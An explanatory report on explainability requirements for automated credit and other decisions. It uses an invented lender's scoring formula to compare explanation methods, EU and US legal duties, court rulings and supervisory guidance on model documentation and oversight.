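# Explainability requirements for automated decision systems: purposes, granularity and robustness of explanations

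## What an explanation of an automated decision is

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into a score or classification, which then determines or strongly influences a decision. Lenders use such systems on loan applications, employers on job applications, and public bodies on welfare, housing and immigration cases. An explanation of such a decision is an account of how it was made, in a form that a particular reader can understand and use. That reader may be the person refused a loan, the auditor who checks the lender, the engineer who maintains the software, or the loan officer who has to tell the applicant.

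Official bodies define explainability differently, and *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition. US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. For the OECD, it means that the people affected by an outcome can understand it from plain information about it. An engineer's diagram of inputs and outputs could meet the US definition but not the OECD's. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) includes the audience in its definition: explainability enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

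People who have to write explanations will find a definition from ordinary-language philosophy easier to work with. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, treat an explanation as the answer to a question, asked or implied, that helps its audience understand. The audience can be a type of person, such as the average customer, so the answer need not fit one individual's way of thinking. One can then check whether the explanation answers the question.

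### One refusal, from data to outcome

Take a small invented lender whose system uses three features. A feature is one input to the model, and here the features are income, debt (both in thousands) and the number of missed payments. The system computes:

The score starts at 40, adds income, and subtracts debt and 5 points for each missed payment. It subtracts a further 10 points if there is at least one missed payment and debt is over 15.

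The lender approves applicants who score 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and one missed payment. The applicant's score is 40 + 30 − 20 − 5 − 10 = 35, so the lender refuses the loan.

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 20 | 1 | 35 | refused |
| Reference A, an average applicant | 40 | 10 | 0 | 70 | approved |
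| Reference B, a narrowly approved applicant | 35 | 18 | 0 | 57 | approved |

The two other rows are included because "why 35?" usually means "why 35 and not something higher?", and the answer depends on what the applicant is compared with. That case, or set of cases, is called the reference input, baseline or background data. Against reference A, the applicant is 35 points behind: 10 for lower income, 10 for higher debt, 5 for the missed payment, and 10 for combining a missed payment with debt over 15. Against reference B, the gap is 22 points, of which income accounts for only 5 and debt for 2. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in an output, so it also has to divide the joint 10 points between debt and the missed payment. Shapley values, a popular way of doing this, average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features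 can be added.

All of this concerns the score, which is only one step on the way to the refusal and depends on data that may be wrong. Suppose the applicant paid on time but a credit register recorded the payment as missed. The correct score would then be 50, an approval, but even an exact account of the formula would not reveal the error. Somebody also had to decide what counts as "debt" before the score could be calculated. An applicant who entered a car loan of 8 and a card balance of 12 will see a single figure of 20. ISO/IEC (2025) warned in the March draft of their specification that a model's input features need not correspond to what a user typed in, because several layers of processing can lie between them.

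The decision also depends on the threshold applied to the score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, showed that explaining a model's prediction and explaining the decision are different tasks. A lender may combine the estimated risk of default with costs and benefits, and so grant credit to a risky borrower who will pay a high interest rate. The paper also describes a credit denial in which income and loan amount carry the largest weights. The applicant cannot tell from those weights whether changing one of the two would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether changing both would still not be enough. In the running example, a lender with a threshold of 35 would have approved the same applicant on the same score, so an explanation of the score alone leaves out the lender's choice of 50 as the threshold.

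The outcome may need its own explanation, separate from that of the tool's output. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that most so-called decision tools produce recommendations. A person can follow or ignore a recommendation. If a loan officer could have overridden the 35 but let it stand, that is part of why the applicant has no loan. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, where opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families and the authorities relied on the results because a computer had produced them. Even a perfect breakdown of a family's risk score would not have explained why the authorities relied on it.

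Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, divide the automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. They argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in poor assumptions about its use, but they don't count how often this happens. They base their argument on English administrative law, where courts mostly review the process behind a decision and not its merits. The running example gives their argument some limited support, since a wrong payment record, a loose definition of debt or a badly chosen threshold could each produce a wrong refusal even if the formula worked as designed.

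### One case or the whole model

An explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many cases. For this lender, the formula is a complete global explanation of the score, and "Your missed payment lowered your score by 15 points" is a local one.

Global and local explanations can differ. For someone with a debt of 10, a first missed payment lowers the score by 5 points. For someone with a debt of 20, it lowers the score by 15. An average over all applicants would fall between these figures and be correct for no one. Górski gives a similar example, in which a model generally puts half its weight on income but credit history decides a particular application. Tajouri and colleagues describe a common global measure that averages the absolute values of each feature's local attributions. This ranks features by influence but drops the sign, so a large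 value for income doesn't show whether income helped or hurt a given person.

### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

Anyone who can add can check the lender's formula. Models of this kind are interpretable as they stand, and small decision trees and logistic regressions are too, for a reader with some training. But publishing a model's contents does not by itself make it readable. ISO/IEC note in their draft that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

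For large neural networks and other opaque models, engineers compute explanations after training, or post hoc. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Suppose the lender's formula were secret and an analyst ran LIME on the refused applicant. If the altered copies kept debt between 18 and 22, the simple model would show that each thousand of debt costs one point. That is correct within that range, but it leaves out the most useful fact about the case, that bringing debt down to 15 removes a 10-point deduction.

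*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common local explanation methods are uninformative if one assumes little or nothing about the model beforehand. They become informative for restricted families of models. For example, SHAP, a method built on Shapley values, is informative for shallow decision trees. This implies that these explanations work best when the model is already fairly simple.

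That strengthens the case for using a readable model where it predicts well enough. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that simple models achieve competitive results on simpler problems, and Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a complex model with superior performance could help a bank manage its risks and serve clients better, and they would allow it under adequate safeguards. The choice depends on how much accuracy the complex model adds, which a lender can measure on its own data before giving up a formula that its staff can read.

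An explanation that is separate from the model can be wrong about it, so its quality needs separate tests. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Sovrano and colleagues stress that a faithful explanation of a discriminatory model shows the discrimination, so faithfulness does not measure fairness. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, random seed, reference input or model version changes in ways that should not matter. Granularity is an explanation's level of detail, meaning how many cases it covers and how finely it divides the inputs. "Debt too high" is a coarse explanation of the refusal, and the line-by-line sum that ends in 35 is a fine-grained one.

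### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An applicant who has followed every step of the calculation may still ask why the threshold is 50, or why one late payment should count so heavily, and more arithmetic will not answer those questions. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which tells the recipient what actually happened in the decision process, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. In their credit example, the explanation is that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. The justification is that the lender's policy is meant to keep people out of financial risk they cannot bear, and that the lender set the level using statistical models and regulatory guidelines.

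Sources use the term "explanation" differently. The ISO/IEC draft uses it as the umbrella term for both a rationale (the causes that affected the decision) and a justification (information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it played any part). Explanations promised in this broad sense may therefore consist of reasons that had no influence on the outcome.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, had already noted that a justification need not describe the actual decision process, which leaves room for abuse. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that filters out job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the community. This reason sounds decent but may conceal discrimination. The invented lender could similarly announce that it does not lend to people whose debts reach two thirds of their income. Many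 people would find that reasonable, and it would take a faithful explanation to show that it is false. An applicant with the same income of 30, the same debt of 20 and a clean payment record scores 50 and gets the loan.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) explains that under administrative law, US courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those reasons later but may not supply new ones. Brandes also draws on the law to distinguish giving adequate reasons from reaching the right result. A lender can, for example, explain a correct refusal badly or document a wrong one well.

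Researchers disagree about what makes a justification succeed. Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer, who study algorithmic accountability, hold that it must appeal to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues hold that the recipient must be able to accept the reasons through argument, and they apply this test to Parcoursup, the platform through which French school-leavers apply to university. Its designers regard it as fully compliant with the law, and rejected applicants mostly do not dispute that. They object that good students deserve the course they chose, and they file about 23,000 formal appeals each year. Parcoursup shows that citing the law may not persuade the people affected. Still, acceptance looks like a poor test on its own, since the company with the neighbourhood filter might pass it, whereas an outsider can at least check a stated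 norm.

Several writers think that affected people need justifications more than technical accounts. Górski observes that nobody expects a judge to provide the neuron firing patterns behind a ruling, and argues that consumers refused credit should likewise get facts, rules and a chain of argument. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) drafted two sample sheets to show what such justifications might look like for a system meant to rate the employability of Austrian jobseekers, which the country's data protection authority halted in 2020. One sheet addresses whether misclassification can harm people and lists points on both sides. The other sets out the ethical principles that the employment agency said it had followed. Their position paper does not test the sheets on jobseekers, so it is unclear whether such sheets help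 anyone decide whether to accept or challenge a rating.

### Four readers of the same refusal

The applicant has two questions. The first is whether the decision is wrong, either because the payment was not late or because it is unfair that one late payment lowers the score by 15 points. Contestability is the ability to find and raise such grounds for objection. The second question is what would change the decision, setting aside whether it is wrong. A counterfactual explanation answers this, for instance that the score would have been 50 with a debt of 15.

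An auditor is more interested in how the system treats all similar applicants than in this one case. They need to know how many people the 10-point deduction pushes below the threshold, and whether those people come disproportionately from one group. They also need to know whether 50 was the approved threshold on the day of the decision, and who approved it. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) includes the ability to establish checks at every stage of development among the auditor's needs. Such checks require records that applicants would not want to read.

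The engineer wants to know whether the system did what its designers intended. When income is 30 and there is one missed payment, raising the debt from 15 to 15.1 lowers the score from 50 to 39.9. The engineer would ask whether repayment really worsens so sharply at that point or whether the drop came from a quirk in old data.

The loan officer has a few minutes on the telephone with the applicant to decide whether the score of 35 should stand or the case should go to review. The ​payment record is the first fact to check, because 15 points depend on it and the applicant is exactly 15 points short.

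## What the law requires for the person affected

The refused applicant's right to an explanation depends on where the lender operates and how it reached the decision. In the European Union, the right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A consumer credit directive and the AI Act add to it. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whatever technology they use. For each of these laws, a team writing requirements for a lender needs to know what triggers the duty, who must explain, what they must tell the applicant, how quickly, and what they may withhold.

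### What triggers the GDPR right

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least contest the decision, state their point of view and ask a human to intervene.

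Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person a binding right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, as well as its significance and likely consequences. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information unprompted, when it collects the data or soon afterwards. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions explanations, but Article 22 does not. Recitals are not binding on their own, and lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all.

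Many lenders buy credit scores from an agency, which makes it harder to tell who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the elements of the calculation and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

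The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender draws strongly on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The CJEU also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not have the information.

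German courts have since disagreed about how much the person has to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* contrasts a May 2024 judgment from Leipzig with rulings from higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich. The Leipzig court accepted an abstract risk that the score would determine a decision as enough, while the higher courts require specific evidence that it determined the decision at issue.

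Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the stricter view in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in April 2019, and a bad rating could have led its system to refuse him payment by invoice or instalments. The credit agency appealed against a ruling in the man's favour, questioning whether it was enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision at some point. The court set aside the ruling because the lower court had not established whether the company had refused him anything.

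The SCHUFA judgment supports both readings, since the CJEU relied on what banks generally do, but the woman who brought the case had in fact been refused a loan. The stricter reading has a practical drawback, because the affected person must provide evidence while the agency and the shop hold the records. The applicant in the running example is better placed to do so. If the lender's system rejects everyone who scores below 50 and no human looks at the file, there is a decision, the score determined it, and the refusal letter is evidence of it. If the loan officer weighs each case and sometimes overrides the score, Article 22 may not apply, and the applicant has to rely on other laws.

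### The "procedure and principles actually applied"

In the leading case on what an explanation must contain, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only one thing about its method, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". When she tried to enforce the judgment, the City of Vienna refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since losing. She challenged the refusal, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the agency had to do.

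The Vienna court's expert had already proposed what CK should receive, and NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* sorts these disclosures by type. The expert said she should get the personal data behind each feature, the exact way the model turned features into a score, her value on each feature, and the intervals of raw data that lead to the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. Under this proposal, the invented lender would have to hand over its formula, the applicant's three figures, the rule that every debt over 15 triggers the same deduction, and a year of other people's scores.

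In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU adopted a different standard. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. The court relied partly on a comparison of translations. The English text of the GDPR has "logic" where the Czech and Polish texts use words closer to "procedure" and "principles", and the court treated the versions as complementary. It also relied on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly state their point of view or contest it. It therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them a genuine right to an explanation, which ended the argument over recital 71.

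Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every computing step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the controller. A lender that sent the applicant the parameters of a neural network would clearly fail. The invented lender's whole formula fits into two sentences, which would probably pass if sent with the applicant's own figures.

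A statement about equal weighting can be true and still explain almost nothing. The invented lender could truthfully tell the applicant that its formula gives equal weight to a thousand of income and a thousand of debt, but the applicant would still not know that one missed payment had lowered their score by 15 points.

The judgment requires that the person can understand which of their data the system used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's unofficial press release on the case, adds "and how they have been used". The addition matters when writing a specification, because a list of inputs would satisfy only the narrower wording. The broader reading fits the ruling better, since such a list would not describe a procedure.

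For profiling of this kind, the CJEU suggested that the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU did not call it that. It offered this form only as a possibility, so a controller may choose another, and it gave no guidance on which change to mention. The refused applicant, for example, would have scored exactly 50 with no missed payment, with a debt of 15, or with an income of 45, and these changes suggest very different next steps.

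The Vienna court had also worried that a controller could invent its explanation. It had reason to, because the information CK received showed very good credit standing, while the phone company had refused her for poor credit standing. The CJEU answered that if the profiling differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain how it reached the actual result. An explanation therefore has to be accurate. But the judgment does not give people like CK a general right to the material they would need to check it, such as the expert's list of other people's scores.

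Checking the input data is easier. The opening words of Article 15(1) give people the right to see their own data, separately from the explanation of the logic, so a lender that only explains its formula has not fully answered the request. If the credit register wrongly recorded the applicant's payment as missed, the applicant would find the error in the copy of the data.

### Trade secrets

A controller that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret, or as other people's personal data, cannot decide for itself to withhold that part. Under the CJEU ruling, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets. An Austrian provision generally denied access wherever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a provision, because the interests must be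 weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

In practice this protects the full algorithm fairly well, since an intelligible explanation rarely requires disclosing it. Disclosure of the weights is more contentious. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affect the score, in what way and with what weight, and that business secrecy does not justify withholding this information. In November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled similarly in the case of a consumer who was refused a loan after scoring 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA has to explain the specific factors and weighting behind that score. Both rulings go further than the CJEU's wording, which does not mention weights. Lenders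 in Germany would be wise to plan to disclose at least the approximate importance of each factor.

### How Austria applied the ruling

Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough and that an explanation must deal with the individual's own case. Companies that invoke trade secrets must show them to the authority. The authority added that it would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that failed to explain.

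Austria's Federal Administrative Court followed in May 2025 with a ruling described in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. A credit agency had answered a person's request for information with three pages and denied making automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2 for this person, both meaning very good creditworthiness. The court found that such scores count as automated decisions when others rely substantially on them. It also rejected the agency's trade secrecy claim, because the agency had never specified what was secret and had not submitted the material despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

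The complaint dated from December 2018, so enforcing a right with a one-month deadline took more than six years. An explanation that arrives years later is of little use to an applicant who needs a loan now, so for most people the quality of the lender's first answer will matter more than anything a court later orders.

An explanation also does not make an unlawful decision lawful. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled on a case in which an energy supplier had refused a man a contract after a fully automated credit check by the agency KSV1870. According to noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, the authority found the scoring unlawful and banned further automated checks on his data without his consent. The decision (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) still requires a complete and intelligible explanation of what happened within four weeks. It was not final,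 and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

A further ruling of June 2026 limits what people can obtain as their own data. An agency had calculated a man's score from general economic statistics, and he wanted to see the figures it had selected for his age and place of residence. The court held that the score is personal data but that the general statistics behind it are not. The court left open whether the agency would have to disclose the statistics as part of the logic under Article 15(1)(h), according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. An applicant whose postcode lowered the score would therefore do better to ask how the postcode counted than to ask for the underlying table.

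### Newer European rules and pending changes

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, applicable since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer takes the final decision. Consumers can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their views and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision. The article sets no specific deadline for the creditor's answer. Consumers rely on the national law that implements the directive, so the details may differ between countries.

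The directive does not define "risks", but a wrong entry in a credit register would be an obvious one for the refused applicant.

The AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals and many uses in recruitment and public benefits. The article sets no deadline and does not require the deployer to explain the model's internal logic.

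The duty falls on the lender, even if an agency or software company supplied the score. As the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case, a buyer of scores often cannot explain them. A lender can address this by including a term in its contract that requires the supplier to provide the necessary information.

Two limits make Article 86 less important for loans. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a consumer borrower will usually rely mostly on the directive and the GDPR. It also applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. If the invented lender's staff wrote the formula by hand, the lender could argue that it does not use an AI system. The GDPR and the directive are not limited to AI systems.

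Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives the right to an explanation, applies from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not by itself delay the right to an explanation. A lender might argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, and that no system falls under Article 86 until they apply. That argument has some merit, but relying on it is risky, and preparing the explanations now takes little extra work if the directive already requires most of their content.

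Changes to the GDPR are further off. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it. This would let lenders automate refusals in more circumstances but would not abolish the right to an explanation in Article 15. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde noted that the GDPR package goes well beyond technical adjustments and expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years. On that estimate, the current text will stay in force until the end of 2027 or later.

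### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether or not a credit decision is automated. A creditor that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The creditor must either include a statement of reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for one. If the applicant asks, the creditor has another 30 days to reply.

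The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B expressly prohibits creditors from telling applicants only that they failed the creditor's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. A notice containing only "You scored 35 and needed 50" is therefore unlawful in the United States, although that statement would be a useful part of a European explanation.

In other respects American law requires less. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor considered or scored, but the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender could name the debt and the missed payment without mentioning the 10-point deduction for having both. It would not have to reveal the threshold or tell the applicant what change would have led to approval.

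The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons from a scoring system. The creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. It may use other methods that give substantially similar results. These two comparisons correspond roughly to references A and B in the running example, and they can disagree:

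- Against reference A, the average applicant, debt comes first with 15 points if the lender splits the joint deduction equally. Income and the missed payment follow with 10 each.
- Against reference B, who only just passed, the missed payment accounts for 15 of the 22 points, income for 5 and debt for 2. Reference B's debt is already over 15, so the missed payment alone brings on the joint deduction.

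Two applicants in exactly the same position at different lenders would see different reasons listed first, debt for one and a missed payment for the other, even though both lenders could have followed the commentary.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it told creditors that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest entry on its sample form is not enough if the entry does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, so lenders no longer have its published view of how the duty to give specific reasons applies to opaque models. The duty itself is statutory and stayed in place, so a lender that does not know which factors lowered an applicant's score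 still cannot write a lawful notice.

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will also require explanations from businesses that use automated technology in place of human decision-making for significant decisions. On request, a business must tell the consumer the purpose of the system, how it processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. The business normally has 45 days to answer and need not reveal trade secrets. However, California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, including the information in most consumer loan files. The rules will therefore matter more to job applicants and tenants than to refused borrowers. Colorado's SB 26-189, which also requires explanations, takes effect on the same day.

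### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more automated decisions, with tighter limits where a company uses sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The company must then give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 15(1)(h) still gives British applicants a right to ask about the logic of a decision. The CJEU's 2023 and 2025 rulings do not bind UK courts, though following them is the cautious course for a British lender.

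### The refused applicant's position under each law

The table assumes that the lender calculated the score of 35 itself.

| Law | When it applies | Who explains, and by when | What the applicant should learn | What the lender may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The system refused the loan without real human involvement | The lender, within one month of a request | The three inputs, how they led to 35, and perhaps that 50 was within reach with no missed payment or a debt of 15 | The full algorithm; trade secrets only if an authority or court agrees |
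| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involved automated processing, even if an officer decided | The lender, on request; no fixed number of days | How the assessment worked, its risks, and how far the 35 settled the matter | Article 18(8) does not address trade secrets |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender relied on a high-risk AI system and no other EU law gives the same right | The lender, on request; no deadline | What role the score played and the main elements of the refusal | The model's inner workings; anything covered by a legal exception |
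| ECOA and Regulation B | Any refusal of credit | The lender, within 30 days of a complete application, or of a later request for reasons | The principal reasons, such as the missed payment and the debt | The formula, the threshold, and how or why each factor counted |
| California rules, from 2027 | Automated technology replaced human judgement and no exemption applies | The business, normally within 45 days of a request | How the system used the data and what the business did with the score | Trade secrets; most consumer loan files are exempt altogether |
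| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | No human was meaningfully involved | The lender, normally within one month of a request | Information about the decision and the logic behind it | Trade secrets, to the extent that UK law protects them |

Accuracy is the strongest requirement that the European and American texts share. The CJEU requires the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the factors actually scored. The European rules also require clarity. To be specific, an American notice must name particular reasons, while a European explanation must connect the person's own data with the result.

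No law in the table prescribes SHAP, LIME or any other method, and none limits how much an explanation may vary when the lender reruns the same method. The lender has to choose the method and decide how much variation to accept. But if the applicant received one letter giving income as the reason for refusal and, after a rerun on the same data, another giving debt, the lender would have to show that both letters accurately described the same refusal.

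## What auditors and engineers need

If the lender sent the applicant two letters with different reasons, an auditor could not tell from the letters alone whether either was accurate. The auditor would need the model, the data it received that day and the settings of the explanation method. An engineer needs much of the same material, mostly to find and repair faults.

Auditors may work for the lender, a supervisory authority or an outside firm. Auditors with access to the lender's records can check far more than those who can only send test cases to the model and read the scores.

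### What the AI Act requires a provider to document

*Article 11* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and to keep that documentation up to date. The provider is usually the organisation that developed the system. A lender that builds its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

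Danish Standards, the national standards body, explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that lawmakers postponed these duties to December 2027 partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines to work from.

The AI Act's Annex IV lists what the file must contain at a minimum. The invented lender could write down its formula in two sentences, but the rest would take more work. The lender would have to explain its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including why the extra deduction starts at a debt of 15 and why it is 10 points. It would also have to describe where its data came from, how staff cleaned it, how accurate the system is for particular groups, and whether the system could discriminate. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The lender must also identify the system's version, explain how it relates to earlier ones,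 and describe the changes made over the system's lifetime.

Two items in the annex deal directly with explanation. They require the provider to describe "the relevance of the different parameters" and to assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The annex does not name an explanation method or set a minimum level of faithfulness. A provider with an opaque model would probably use global feature attributions to describe the parameters' relevance. The annex requires test reports on the system but does not expressly require any on the explanation method, so an auditor should ask for reports on the method too.

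Article 13 requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider would have a weak case for reading "where applicable" as excusing a system with no such ability, because the transparency requirement would still apply. The instructions must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

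Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Both the instructions and the technical file must describe the measures for doing this, so an auditor can compare these descriptions with what loan officers see on their screens.

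### American guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors in the United States treat explanation as one part of checking a model. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011.

The agencies discuss interpretability measures under "conceptual soundness", the part of validation that examines a model's design, assumptions and data. A validator can examine the underlying theory of some models, but for others the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore choose benchmarking without computing any feature attributions.

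The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Banks still have a legal duty to give refused borrowers specific reasons.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models in general but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must use their own risk management practices to decide on suitable controls for these systems. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would have less guidance than one that used a conventional statistical model.

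The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If the invented lender's staff chose the deductions by hand, its formula might fall outside the guidance. If they estimated the deductions statistically from past loans, the same formula would probably count as a model. An auditor couldn't tell which from the formula alone and would have to ask how the staff set the deductions.

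Even a small lender could adopt "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. The agencies apply the same principles to purchased models. A vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but the bank should still understand the model's design and monitor its results.

### What supervisors can expect from explanation tools

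Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from five countries, including the American guidance that SR 26-2 later replaced. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The others implied it, for example through the expectation that directors understand a model well enough to challenge it.

They also listed known limits of explanation tools. An explanation may misrepresent the model's actual decision, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a broader population. A misleading explanation can look plausible, and there is no generally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete. The lack of a metric is especially awkward for supervisors because a bank cannot report a single number to prove that its explanations are good enough.

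They suggest that banks use several methods together, set explainability standards for each use and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. The justification could include a comparison of how the two models perform in a range of scenarios. Uses that affect customers or could cause large losses would have to meet higher standards.

The paper proposes letting banks use some models that do not fully meet those standards, provided that the models clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones. In return, banks would test frequently whether results are stable and repeatable, monitor outputs, strengthen human oversight and install automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the permitted uses or apply a stricter floor to the results.

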